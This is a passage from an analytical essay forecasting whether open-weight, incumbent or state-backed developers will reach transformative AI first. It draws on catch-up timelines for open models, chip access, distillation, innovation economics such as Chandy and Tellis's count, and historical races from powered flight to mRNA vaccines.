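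In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts his estimate with K3's release ten weeks later, which it treats as a sign of how fast an American lead can shrink. But K3 had caught up mostly in other areas, so its release didn't show that he was wrong.

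### Whether followers can overtake

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is the most optimistic analysis for open models. It divides recent AI history into three eras and measures how long an open model took to match the first closed model of each. It uses different tests for each era because old tests become too easy to separate new models.

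| Era | First closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2022 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 20 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 update, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

The time open models take to catch up roughly halves in each era. That is impressive, but it rests on three cases and depends on the choice of starting model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the third era's tests, and open models took six months to match it. If GPT-5.2 is the starting point, the time fell by less than a third from the second era to the third.

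Even if the gap kept halving exactly, to about 2.4 months and then 1.2, an open developer would still be behind. To lead, it would have to start an era, and a closed laboratory started all three of these. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a frontier laboratory makes an advance, and the others work out what it did and copy it.

Extending recent trend lines gives no clear answer either. scaling01 found that Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never on Epoch AI's. The Artificial Analysis index can't go above 100, which could make the leaders seem to slow near the top, but Moonshot's scores still rose faster after a correction for this limit.

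Epoch AI's essay explains why following might be much easier than leading. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company with a tenth of the computing power can compensate by finding better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only finding better methods can put it ahead, but the other two help it catch up, which makes it easier to overtake the leaders later.

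A shortage of chips might help a laboratory find better methods, because it forces researchers to look for ways to use less computing power. DeepSeek's engineers have invented several techniques that other laboratories adopted. A leader with a very large training run may also avoid risky ideas because a failure would cost much more. But most of a laboratory's computing power goes into experiments, so a company with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. Some good ideas also help only at large scale. Epoch AI concludes that smaller laboratories probably don't innovate faster, and notes that OpenAI and Google developed most of the major advances, including reasoning models.

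An open developer that made an important discovery would have trouble keeping its advantage. Open models trail the leading models by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's index, so the discovery would have to produce about as much progress as there was from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 just for the developer to catch up. The leaders could also copy the idea and apply far more chips to it, as they could with a newcomer's idea, and publishing the model would make copying easier.

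### Learning from rivals' outputs

Training on another model's answers, loosely called *distillation*, may explain much of how followers stay close to the leaders. In one experiment described by Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a science test, while models trained on its outputs scored between 62.1% and 33.8%, the lowest score coming from the smallest model. These models gained much of R1's ability cheaply, but none did better than R1.

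Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make a follower's computing power go several times as far. If the factor is four, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to 2.5-fold. This gain applies mostly to abilities that the stronger model already has. A developer can go further with reinforcement learning, but that again takes computing power.

The US government considers distillation a form of theft. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused groups, mostly Chinese, of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable to build K3, as Quartz (2026) reported.

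It is unclear how much this helped K3. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, argues that distillation contributed little at most, and that K3 is mainly the result of Moonshot applying known methods well with far fewer resources. The dates partly support this. Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, which is enough time to influence the last stage of training but probably not to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. But Moonshot could have learned from earlier Claude models over a longer period.

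If Moonshot depends heavily on American models, it will fall behind when the leading laboratories stop selling access to their best ones. If Lambert is right that it doesn't, it could keep making progress without them, and its chance of being first is higher than its record as a follower suggests.

### Chips

A Chinese developer with the right idea would still need the hardware to use it. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of getting restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. Schwartz reported in July, in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, that the Commerce Department was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to such chips, and that officials had begun to discuss putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist. Depending on whether the accusation is true, Moonshot either built K3 with chips it might soon lose access to or is more efficient than American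 officials think.

China's own chips are a partial substitute. Huawei has announced that its systems can run K3.1 Pro, but running a finished model is much easier than training one. In November TechNode carried a report that DeepSeek planned to train its next major model, V5, on Huawei chips. If V5 is close to the frontier, export controls will look much less important.

In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the computing gap between the United States and China was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. American companies are building data centers with millions of chips, while Chinese companies face export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. China could catch up in chipmaking over a longer period, so Chinese developers have a better chance of being first if transformative AI arrives later.

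### Whether a developer would still publish

An open developer could reach the threshold first and then decide not to release the system. Its reasons for publishing today are largely commercial. Free weights attract users, make the company better known and let others supply the computing power to run the model. A system that makes AI research ten times as fast would be worth far more to the developer if kept private. Publishing it would give every competitor the same advantage, and American competitors have more chips to run it on.

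Moonshot has already started to withhold some capabilities from its open models. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before the open release. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, a version trained without those cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81% and the older K3 33.3%. The restriction was mild, since the released version still did much better than K3, but it means that the leading open developer trained a version that was stronger in one dangerous area than the one it published.

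Governments could also block the release of weights. The Trump administration has defended open-weight models even while accusing Moonshot of theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Beijing has let Chinese companies publish their weights so far, but it might stop if one of them had a decisive lead because, as AISI points out, nobody can take back weights once people have downloaded them.

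A forecaster can estimate the chance that the first system will be open by multiplying two probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a company known for open weights crosses the threshold first, and a 40% chance that it then publishes that system within six months. The chance of both is 4%. The second probability could be much higher if a company can cross the threshold without noticing, since it might publish the model before anyone realized what it could do.

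### An open copy soon afterwards

An open model is much more likely to match the first closed system within a year or so than to be first. Open developers have matched every earlier closed advance, usually within months. They also don't need to keep up with an accelerating leader, because the threshold is fixed. If a closed laboratory crosses AIR-10 in January 2029 and the best open developer needs ten more months of work to cross it, an open equivalent arrives in November 2029, however far ahead the leader is by then.

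The delay could be longer than past ones if the leader keeps its system private. Followers would then have no outputs to learn from and might not know for some time that anyone had reached transformative AI. They could also run short of chips, or choose not to publish. But open models that are already good at research would help their developers catch up faster.

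## Whether incumbents or newcomers introduced past radical technologies

Whether one of today's AI leaders or a newcomer reaches transformative AI first depends partly on how established firms behave when a much better technology becomes possible. Economists have studied this since the 1960s, and their theories reach opposite conclusions depending on a few assumptions. In the best-known count of actual cases, newcomers introduced most of the radical products before the Second World War, and incumbents introduced most of them afterwards.

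### What an incumbent stands to gain and lose

Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than an outsider, because its new product would replace one it already sells. If a monopolist earns 40 a year from its old product and would earn 100 from a new one, it gains only 60 by innovating. A newcomer has no old profit to lose, so it would gain the full 100 and should be willing to spend more on research. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

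In that example the new product makes the old one worthless, but Arrow showed that the result also holds for smaller improvements. Suppose an item costs $60 to make, and people buy 100 − *p* units when the price is *p* dollars. A monopolist maximizes its profit by charging $80, which earns it $400 on 20 units. If an invention cuts the cost to $50, the monopolist's best price is $75 and its profit rises to $625, so the invention is worth $225 to it. In a competitive industry, producers would already be selling 40 units at $60. An inventor could charge them a royalty of $10 a unit and collect $400.

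The outsider's relative advantage shrinks as the invention gets bigger. If the cost falls to $10 instead, the invention is worth $1,625 to the monopolist and $2,025 to the outside inventor. The outsider's incentive is therefore 25% larger than the monopolist's, compared with 78% larger for the small invention.

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent in a monopolized market, so it could safely wait. In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered what happens when an outsider can invent too. Suppose the incumbent keeps 100 if it moves first and 20 if it moves second, so it has 80 at stake. An entrant that wins might earn only 30, because it has to share the market with the incumbent. The incumbent has more at stake because one monopolist earns more than two competitors combined, so it should outspend the entrant.

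Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this literature, lists the assumptions behind the result: whoever spends most on research is certain to win, the winner's patent blocks every other way into the market, and nobody competes with the incumbent's old product. The old product must also keep some value. If the new one makes it worthless, a winning entrant earns the full 100 and leaves the incumbent with nothing, so both have 100 at stake.

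In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum 1982), spending more on research raises a firm's chance of making the discovery but doesn't guarantee it. The incumbent keeps earning its old profit until some firm succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry. In the first example, the old profit was 40 and the new profit was 100. If the incumbent's research fails, it keeps the 40 only if its rival fails too. If the rival has a 10% chance of success, an incumbent that fails can expect to keep 36, so success is worth 64 more than failure. If the rival has a 90% chance, success is worth 96 more. The newcomer gains 100 from success in both cases. So when the new product makes the old one worthless, the incumbent spends less than the newcomer, though only slightly less if it thinks the newcomer is likely to succeed.

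Reinganum (1985) extended this to a series of innovations and found that a more inventive challenger soon displaces each temporary monopolist. But Gilbert notes that if the old product remains a close substitute for the new one, the incumbent may invest more than twice as fast as an entrant.

Reinganum's models also leave out experience. A firm's chance of discovery depends only on its current spending, which poorly describes AI laboratories that build on years of code, data and earlier models. Gilbert describes other models in which the first firm to accumulate a fixed amount of research wins. In these models, a firm that is slightly ahead can make the others give up. When discovery is uncertain, the leader usually remains the favorite, but it can also rely on what it already knows and do less research, while a follower works harder and catches up.

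For AI, the replacement effect is probably small. If transformative AI earned a hundred times as much as today's products, a laboratory now earning 40 would gain 3,960 and a newcomer 4,000, a difference of 1%. The leading laboratories also can't protect their old profits by waiting, since competitors would soon make their models obsolete. In *Innovation by Leaders*, Etro finds in theory that the replacement effect disappears and the leader invests more than any outsider if anyone can enter the race and the leader can commit to its research spending in advance. Google has the most to lose, because an AI system that answers questions competes with its search advertising.

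Gilbert and Newbery's argument is also weaker for AI because no laboratory has a monopoly to defend. If Anthropic beats a newcomer to some advance, it still has to compete with OpenAI and Google, which share the benefit of keeping the newcomer out. Incentives therefore don't clearly favor incumbents or newcomers, and firms' ability to make the change matters more.

### Why capable firms miss some changes

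An established firm may have the money, skills and motive to adopt a new technology and still handle it badly. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, explain this by distinguishing between knowing how a product's parts work and knowing how they fit together. They call a change that keeps the parts but rearranges them an architectural innovation.

"Architectural Innovation" (Henderson and Clark, 1990) gives the example of a company that makes large ceiling fans. A better blade is an incremental improvement, which the company can handle easily. Central air conditioning is a radical change, and everyone at the company can see that it requires new knowledge. A portable fan is harder to judge. The company understands its blade, motor and controls well, but the motor now sits in the room with the user, and the motor size, blade size and housing weight affect each other in new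 ways. Much of what the engineers know is still useful, but some of it will mislead them.

Henderson and Clark explain that firms stop comparing different arrangements once an industry settles on a standard design. After carmakers had chosen the gasoline engine, for instance, their engineers concentrated on improving the parts rather than reconsidering the choice with each new model. Their knowledge of how the parts fit together became embedded in the firm's routines, where people have difficulty noticing that it has gone out of date.

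Xerox invented the core technology of the plain-paper copier. When competitors brought out smaller and more reliable machines in the mid-1970s, Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive one and lost half its market share in that time. RCA's engineers built a prototype of a portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony, then small and fairly new, entered the American market with such radios, and for years it made them with technology licensed from RCA.

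David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed AI systems that learn continuously from their work, which might be a change of this kind. Today's laboratories train a model, test it and then serve a fixed version to customers, and large laboratories tend to treat these as separate jobs. A system that learned continuously might use familiar chips, networks and training methods, but it would merge the three jobs. A newcomer could organize itself around the merged process from the start.

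So far, though, the leading AI companies have adapted much faster than Xerox did. Reasoning models also changed how the stages of training fit together, by giving far more weight to reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's main competitors adopted them within months.

### Chandy and Tellis's count

Stories like those of Xerox and RCA are memorable because a dominant company lost, so they may not be typical. In *The Incumbent's Curse?*, Chandy and Tellis (2000) tried to correct for this by choosing their cases according to fixed rules. They started with 49 categories of consumer durables and office products that each sold more than a million units in 1994. They used histories and old periodicals to identify 93 significant innovations in these categories since 1850. They found reliable information on every important variable for 64 of these innovations, including the first telephone, electric toaster,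 microwave oven and laptop computer.

Three experts then gave each innovation two scores from 1 to 9, one for how much its core technology differed from the previous generation's and one for how much more it offered users. Chandy and Tellis counted an innovation as radical if it averaged at least 5 on each, and 53 of the 64 did.

The study credited each innovation to the firm that first sold it. It classed that firm as an incumbent if the firm was making or selling products of the previous generation when the new one came out, and otherwise as a newcomer, even if it was a giant in another industry. Philips was an incumbent when it introduced the compact disc player because it already sold tape recorders.

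The plain-paper copier shows how much this rule matters. Its inventor, Chester Carlson, is often cited as an outsider whom big companies turned away, and Kodak did pass up the chance to develop his idea. But Haloid, the medium-sized firm that eventually sold the copier and later renamed itself Xerox, already made photographic copiers, so it was an incumbent under the rule.

Newcomers introduced 53% of the radical innovations and incumbents 47%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Chandy and Tellis also divided the firms by size, counting those with more than 2,500 employees as large.

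| | Small and medium firms | Large firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 42% | 11% | 53% |
| Incumbents | 17% | 30% | 47% |

Most successful newcomers were small or medium-sized, while most successful incumbents were large. Newcomers did well as a group partly because there were so many of them, but a typical small firm did not have a good chance. Large firms never made up more than 0.25% of American manufacturers in the years studied, yet they introduced 42% of the innovations in the whole sample.

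Incumbents and newcomers each introduced about half of the radical innovations in the sample, but the majority shifted from one group to the other over time. The percentages imply that the sample has 30 radical innovations from before the end of the Second World War and 23 from after it.

| Period | From newcomers | From incumbents | From large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war's end | 73% | 27% | 17% |
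| After the war | 26% | 74% | 74% |

Chandy and Tellis offer two explanations, which they call exploratory. One is that new products had become so complex that most small firms lacked the money and technical skill to develop them. The other is that many large companies had split themselves into independent divisions, some of which had no stake in the old product. Seiko was already a leading maker of mechanical watches when a contest between two of its divisions produced the first quartz watch in 1969.

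The reversal is large, but it is based on few cases. Incumbents introduced 17 of the 23 later innovations, or 74%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 87%. Chandy and Tellis also dropped 29 of their original 93 innovations for lack of information. Records of small, short-lived companies are presumably the hardest to find, so the missing cases may include more newcomers.

The count also can't easily separate incumbency from size, because the incumbents' share and the large firms' share both rose to 74% after the war. When Chandy and Tellis included both factors in a regression, they found that large firms' innovations had become more radical over time relative to those of smaller firms, while incumbency made no significant difference. The regression explains how radical an innovation was, not who introduced it, but it suggests that resources may matter more than a position in the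 old market. If so, the postwar record also bodes well for a rich newcomer such as Amazon.

### Later evidence for and against

The hard disk drive industry is a well-known counterexample. Chandy and Tellis themselves cite earlier research finding that a newcomer started every move to a smaller disk format. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) used data on disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998 to estimate why incumbents were slower to innovate. Its model separates the effects of the threat to existing sales, the incentive to move before competitors, and differences in cost. Incumbents had a strong incentive to move early and much lower innovation costs than entrants, but the threat to their existing sales explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between the two groups.

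The disk drive case is good evidence that Arrow's replacement effect can outweigh Gilbert and Newbery's motive to move first, even in a high-technology industry long after World War II. It is weaker evidence about how often that happens, because disk drives became a famous case when the incumbents did so badly, whereas Chandy and Tellis chose their products without knowing who had won.

Established firms produced most of the radical patents in a study of industries including drugs, computers, semiconductors and cars. The business scholar J.P. Eggers describes this research, which he did with Aseem Kaul, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation*. They looked for patents that cited unusual combinations of earlier work, which they took as a sign of a radical idea. The firms with the strongest abilities had the least motivation to try something radical, because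 their current methods were working. Struggling firms tried more often, but usually in areas where they lacked the ability to succeed.

A firm's expectations may determine whether success makes it complacent. In *What Will the Future Bring?*, Chandy, Prabhu and Antia (2003) combined laboratory experiments with a study of how traditional banks responded to internet banking. They argue that managers who expect a new technology to make their products obsolete invest more in it than managers who expect it to have no effect, and report that the most "paranoid" firms were the most aggressive innovators. The leading AI companies fit this description well. They replace their own best models every few months, and Anthropic plans its business on the assumption that much stronger ones are coming.

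A broader study, *How Destructive is Innovation?*, used data on American private businesses from 1983 to 2013 and concluded that most productivity growth came from incumbents, largely through improvements to their own products. This is only indirect evidence about radical technologies, because thousands of small improvements can add up to more growth than one radical invention. The study also defines an entrant as a firm less than five years old. By that definition, xAI is still an entrant in December 2026, although it had a frontier model in February 2025. Anthropic stopped being an entrant earlier in 2026.

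### How well the count transfers to AI

Consumer durables and office products are a distant reference class for transformative AI. Chandy and Tellis warn against applying their results to other kinds of products, and their sample has no drugs, aircraft or weapons. Every innovation in it went on sale, and nearly all the first sellers were companies. The sample therefore can't help forecast whether a private or state-led project will reach transformative AI first, though the record of government-led American innovations can. The sample also ends in 1998, so it can't show whether the postwar pattern has continued since then.

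A trusted brand and good relations with shops helped incumbents sell new appliances, but they would do little to speed up an AI laboratory's own research. Money and technical skill matter in both cases. Frontier AI is extremely expensive and complex, and Chandy and Tellis think high cost and complexity turned the odds in favor of incumbents. The postwar figure of 74% is therefore a better starting point than the overall 47%.

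The study's measure of size suits AI companies poorly because it counts employees. That was reasonable within the study's sample, where firms with more employees also had higher sales and more assets. But Safe Superintelligence has only about 50 staff and has raised about $8 billion. The measure would put it in the same size class as Haloid, whose first $25,000 payment toward the new copier was a large share of its yearly profit of $138,000. A forecaster can therefore learn little about a company like Safe Superintelligence from the past success of small newcomers.

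The study also records who first sold a product, not who first made one work. RCA had a working transistor radio in its laboratory and did nothing with it, so a count of first sales would give it no credit. A capability threshold such as AIR-10 would count the laboratory version. Counting working versions would probably credit incumbents with more firsts, because only incumbents have existing sales to protect by holding back an invention. Eggers and Kaul's patent data, which measure invention more directly, point the same way. But a newcomer that sells nothing could also cross an AI threshold in private, and Chandy and Tellis's method would miss it.

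The hardest problem is defining an incumbent. Under Chandy and Tellis's rule, whether a firm is an incumbent depends on what counts as the previous generation. For ChatGPT, that could be the search engine, which would make Google an incumbent and OpenAI a newcomer, or the language models OpenAI had been selling since 2020, which would make OpenAI an incumbent. For six innovations in their sample that had no earlier product to replace, Chandy and Tellis used the service that had met the same need, such as a human answering service for the telephone answering machine. If transformative AI mainly replaces human work, the incumbents under that rule would be staffing agencies and contract research firms, and every AI laboratory would be a newcomer.

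| What makes a firm an incumbent | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a frontier developer in December 2026 | Incumbent | Incumbent | Incumbent |
| It was a frontier developer in mid-2020 | Incumbent | Incumbent | Newcomer |
| It was a large technology company before 2015 | Incumbent | Newcomer | Newcomer |
| It sells the human work that the new system replaces | Newcomer | Newcomer | Newcomer |

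A forecaster can use any of these definitions, but can't apply a base rate measured with one definition to a group defined by another. On the obvious reading of Chandy and Tellis's rule, the previous generation consists of today's AI models. Even then, the incumbents are a much larger group than the frontier developers. Anyone who sells one of these models counts, including Moonshot, Amazon and Thinking Machines, because a company can be an incumbent without being a leader, as Haloid was.

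Chandy and Tellis also classify a firm by whether it was in the market when the new product came out, while an attribute forecast fixes the list of incumbents on the day of the forecast. Suppose a company is founded in 2027, starts selling AI models in 2030 and builds the first transformative system in 2035. Chandy and Tellis would count it as an incumbent, but it would be a newcomer in a forecast made in December 2026.

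Both differences make 74% too high a base rate for today's leaders. A forecaster can correct it by multiplying it by the chance that the successful seller of earlier AI models is also a frontier developer now. Suppose that chance is 90% if transformative AI arrives in 2028, because few others could catch up by then, and 60% if it arrives in 2040. The base rate for today's leaders is then 0.74 × 0.9 = 67% for 2028 and 0.74 × 0.6 = 44% for 2040. These chances are only illustrations, but with any similar figures the base rate for today's leaders is much higher if transformative AI comes soon.

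## When states won past technology races and when they lost

Chandy and Tellis's count can't show how companies fare against states. Four famous races are more useful for that: those to produce the first airplane, atomic bomb, draft of the human genome and mRNA vaccine against Covid-19. A state project won outright only in the race for the bomb.

### Powered flight, 1903

Samuel Langley seemed the obvious person to build the first airplane. He ran the Smithsonian Institution, and in 1896 two of his unmanned, steam-powered models had flown, one of them up to 4,200 feet. He then obtained $50,000 from the War Department to build a machine that could carry a person (*The Feud Between The Wright Brothers & The Smithsonian*, Invention & Technology). The department advanced half and promised the rest once he showed substantial progress (Grinder and Cooper, *Winning Without Subsidies*, 2017). He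 spent $73,000 in total, including Smithsonian funds (*The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*). His staff, which included an engineer, seven machinists and three carpenters, worked in a heavily guarded building to keep the design secret (*The Langley Aerodrome*, WETA, 2012).

Wilbur and Orville Wright spent less than $1,000, which they earned from their bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio. That figure excludes their own labor, and they did most of the mechanical work themselves. Langley paid his ten workmen about $800 a month, or $80 each. If the brothers had paid themselves the same for half of every year from 1899 to 1903, their total would have been about $5,800, still only 8% of Langley's.

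In late 1901, two years before the first flight, an informed observer would have expected either Langley to succeed or nobody to. That September the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* that a machine able to carry one person at will required "some new metal or some new force". He pointed out that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much. He expected the first successful flyer to carry nothing heavier than an insect. Wilbur Wright later confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother people would not fly for fifty years.

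Newcomb was right that size was a problem, and Langley's full-size Aerodrome failed because of it. It was about four times as big as the models, and according to Smithsonian Magazine, the same structure could not hold together at that scale. On October 7, 1903, the Aerodrome fell off its launching houseboat into the Potomac River. Wilbur Wright wrote in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1903) that it was "our turn to throw now". On December 8, Langley's machine broke up before it left the launching rail. The Army's observer concluded that a practical machine would still take "years of constant work and study by experts". Nine days after the crash, the Wrights made four flights in North Carolina, the longest of them 852 feet.

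The Wrights won because they treated flight as a problem of control. Their engine had 12 horsepower (Linda Hall Library) and Langley's had 52, but Langley's pilot could barely steer. *The Wrights*, from the Library of Congress, traces their success to Wilbur's insight that a pilot could control an aircraft by twisting its wings, and to their discovery that the published data on wing design were wrong. They tested their ideas in a homemade wind tunnel and on three gliders large enough to carry a person, so they never had to scale up a model.

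The Wright brothers flew nearly three years before the next widely accepted flight, Alberto Santos-Dumont's in Paris in the autumn of 1906. But few people knew of their lead, because they did not fly in public until 1908. They had tried to interest the US government before then. In October 1905 the engineer Octave Chanute wrote that he was glad they would give it "another chance" to acquire the invention (*Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, 1905). The government had funded a losing competitor, and the Army did not buy a Wright airplane until 1909, almost six years after the brothers' first flight.

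### The atomic bomb, 1945

Five powers started nuclear programs during the Second World War, and only the American one grew into an industrial project. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) puts its cost at $1.83 billion, or about 0.75% of one year's US GDP. At its peak in 1944 it took about 0.4% of GDP and employed around 125,000 people. Between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists worked on it. The government directed and paid for all of it, but outside organizations did much of the work. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford.

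The other atomic bomb programs were tiny. Japan had about 100 researchers, and in 1943 the Soviet Union had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Britain was ahead on theory at first but then joined forces with the Americans. Germany spent about 10 million marks. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) estimate in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that a mark put about as much strain on Germany's economy as a dollar did on America's. By that measure, the American effort was almost 200 times as large as Germany's.

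Yet an insider in August 1943 might well have predicted that Germany would build the bomb first. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* records that for most of the war, the Manhattan Project's scientists and administrators firmly believed they were racing the Germans. Germany had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, but the Allies only established in November 1944 that it had no bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. Popp and colleagues go further and argue that Germany never started a bomb program.

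Germany did have the money, since it spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, roughly as heavy a burden as the Manhattan Project was for the United States. Popp and colleagues think that Germany still could not have built a uranium bomb, but that a determined effort starting by mid-1940 would have had a small chance of producing a few plutonium bombs.

The United States nearly started too late as well. For three years, a badly managed committee ran its program and spent only about $15 million. In 1941 the British sent a report explaining how a bomb could work, and the committee's head filed it away without showing it to the scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly to America to find out why nobody had replied. After the government committed to the project in September 1942, it spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as it had in the previous three. The British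 had estimated in their report that a uranium plant would cost $20 million, but the real plants cost over 40 times that. If officials had known the true cost in 1941, they might have put the project off until after the war.

Ord separates "insight", which a few talented people can supply, from "grind", which takes money and labor. Scientific work accounted for only 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost, and the Oak Ridge complex, which mainly separated uranium, for 60%. Ord warns that these shares understate the importance of insight, because no country could quickly find more first-rate scientists at any price. Still, several countries understood the basic physics and only one built the factories, which suggests that the decisive step was the industrial effort.

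The centrifuge complicates this account. During the war, American engineers gave up on using centrifuges to separate uranium. Small teams later made them work with fairly minor changes, and they were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. A better idea could therefore have replaced much of the laborious work. The United States won without the centrifuge because it had enough resources to use worse methods.

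The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. Without spying, it would probably have taken one or two years longer. The Soviet government also knew, once Hiroshima had proved that a bomb was possible, that a much larger program would not be wasted. Houghton found that American officials had not expected a Soviet bomb before 1953.

### The human genome, 2000

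The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read all 3 billion letters of human DNA by 2005, for about $3 billion. Two US agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, paid for most of it, and a British charity, the Wellcome Trust, later joined them. Thousands of researchers in six countries took part. In May 1998 Craig Venter, a former NIH scientist, announced that a new company, Celera, would read the genome in three years for $300 million. *Managing “Big Science”* (Lambright, 2002) describes the race that followed.

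Celera's advantage was partly technical. Its parent company also owned the leading maker of sequencing machines, and Celera was to get 300 of the newest ones, worth $300,000 each. Celera also used a faster method. It skipped the public project's first step of dividing the genome into large pieces and working out their order, and instead shredded the whole genome at once and used a supercomputer to find where the fragments overlapped.

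An observer in June 1998 would have had trouble predicting whether the public project or Venter's company, Celera, would sequence the human genome first. The public project had spent $1 billion and read about 4% of the genome. But most geneticists thought Venter's method of reassembling the genome from fragments would fail, because human DNA repeats itself so often that many fragments look alike. The head of NIH said nobody would know for at least 18 months whether the method could work. The cautious forecast was that the public project would finish in 2005, and the bold one was that Celera would finish in 2001. Neither forecast accounted for how quickly the public project would react to Celera.

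Within three days of Venter's announcement, the Wellcome Trust said it would double its support. Francis Collins, who led the public project, bought the same new machines, concentrated 85% of the work in five centers and aimed first for a rough draft covering 90% of the genome. He eventually moved the deadline for the draft to spring 2000. Celera's parent company sold machines to both sides, and its head later said they had "set off an arms race".

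On June 26, 2000, President Clinton announced that Celera and the public project had both finished drafts of the human genome, and the White House treated the race as a tie. Celera was probably ahead. Travis reports in *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone* that Celera claimed to have assembled over 99.9% of the genome, while the public project had sequenced a little over 85%. But Celera had used the public project's data, which the project released daily, so the two results were not independent. The two sides had also negotiated when to declare victory, a point the geneticist Philip Green called "wholly arbitrary", so nobody can say by how much either side won. If the threshold had been a polished, nearly complete genome, the public project would have won alone in 2003. By then, Celera's parent company had moved it into drug development.

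In the late 1980s, the biologist Walter Gilbert tried to start a company to sequence the genome, but investors turned him down because the payoff was too distant and the cost too high. Ten years of public spending then improved the methods and machines enough that a company could afford to enter. Lambright notes that the public project and the company spent about the same amount on their drafts between 1998 and 2001.

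The public project responded quickly because it already had laboratories, staff and a budget, but no single government controlled it. NIH could not give orders to the Wellcome Trust or the Department of Energy, which once nearly made its own deal with Celera.

### The first mRNA vaccines, 2020

In December 2018, nobody knew of the virus that causes Covid-19. The sensible guess for who would make the first vaccine in a future pandemic was one of the four companies that earned most of the world's vaccine revenue: GSK, Merck, Sanofi and Pfizer. The fastest vaccine developed until then, against mumps, had taken about four years. No regulator had approved a medicine based on messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries genetic instructions. An mRNA vaccine gets the body's cells to make one of a virus's proteins, so the immune system learns to recognize it.

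Two young companies had invested heavily in mRNA technology. BioNTech, founded in Mainz in 2008, had about 1,300 employees at the end of 2019. Moderna, an American company founded in 2010, had about 800. Neither had an approved product. BioNTech had already agreed to develop a flu vaccine with Pfizer, and in March 2020 the two companies extended their partnership to Covid-19. Pfizer had about 88,000 employees and ran a trial with some 44,000 volunteers, which BioNTech could hardly have managed alone.

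Public money helped both projects, but Moderna depended on the state much more. The German government granted BioNTech up to €375 million. Pfizer took no American money for development, but in July the US government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorized the vaccine. NIH scientists helped design Moderna's vaccine and ran its first trial, and the US government committed up to $955 million to its development, in addition to buying doses.

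Britain authorized the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on December 2, 2020. The United States followed on December 11 and authorized Moderna's a week later, so the two mRNA projects finished almost together. Most established companies were slower. AstraZeneca, working with Oxford University, got its first authorization on December 30. Merck gave up on both its candidates in January 2021, and Europe did not approve Sanofi and GSK's joint vaccine until November 2022.

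The decisive idea behind the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 dated from 2005, when Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania showed how to alter mRNA so that it provoked a much weaker harmful immune reaction. After many more years of work on delivering mRNA into cells, companies could design a vaccine within days of seeing a virus's genetic sequence. BioNTech and Moderna had this method, and they got the industrial capacity for testing and manufacturing from a large company or from the government.

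The private victory also depends on what counts as a finished vaccine. In June 2020 China approved a vaccine for its armed forces that the company CanSino had developed with military scientists. In August Russia registered one from the state-run Gamaleya Institute before any large trial had tested it. State-linked projects won by months if official permission is enough, but BioNTech and Pfizer won if a large trial must first show that the vaccine works.

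### What the four races have in common

Four conditions help explain who won: whether a market existed before anyone succeeded, whether the project cost more than private funders could afford, whether the decisive step was an idea or an industrial effort, and whether the state knew in time that the race mattered.

| Race | Market before success | Cost beyond private means | Decisive step | State knew in time | First |
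|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | No | No | Idea | Yes, but it backed Langley | Private newcomer |
| Atomic bomb | No | Yes | Mostly industrial effort | Yes, after three slow years | State |
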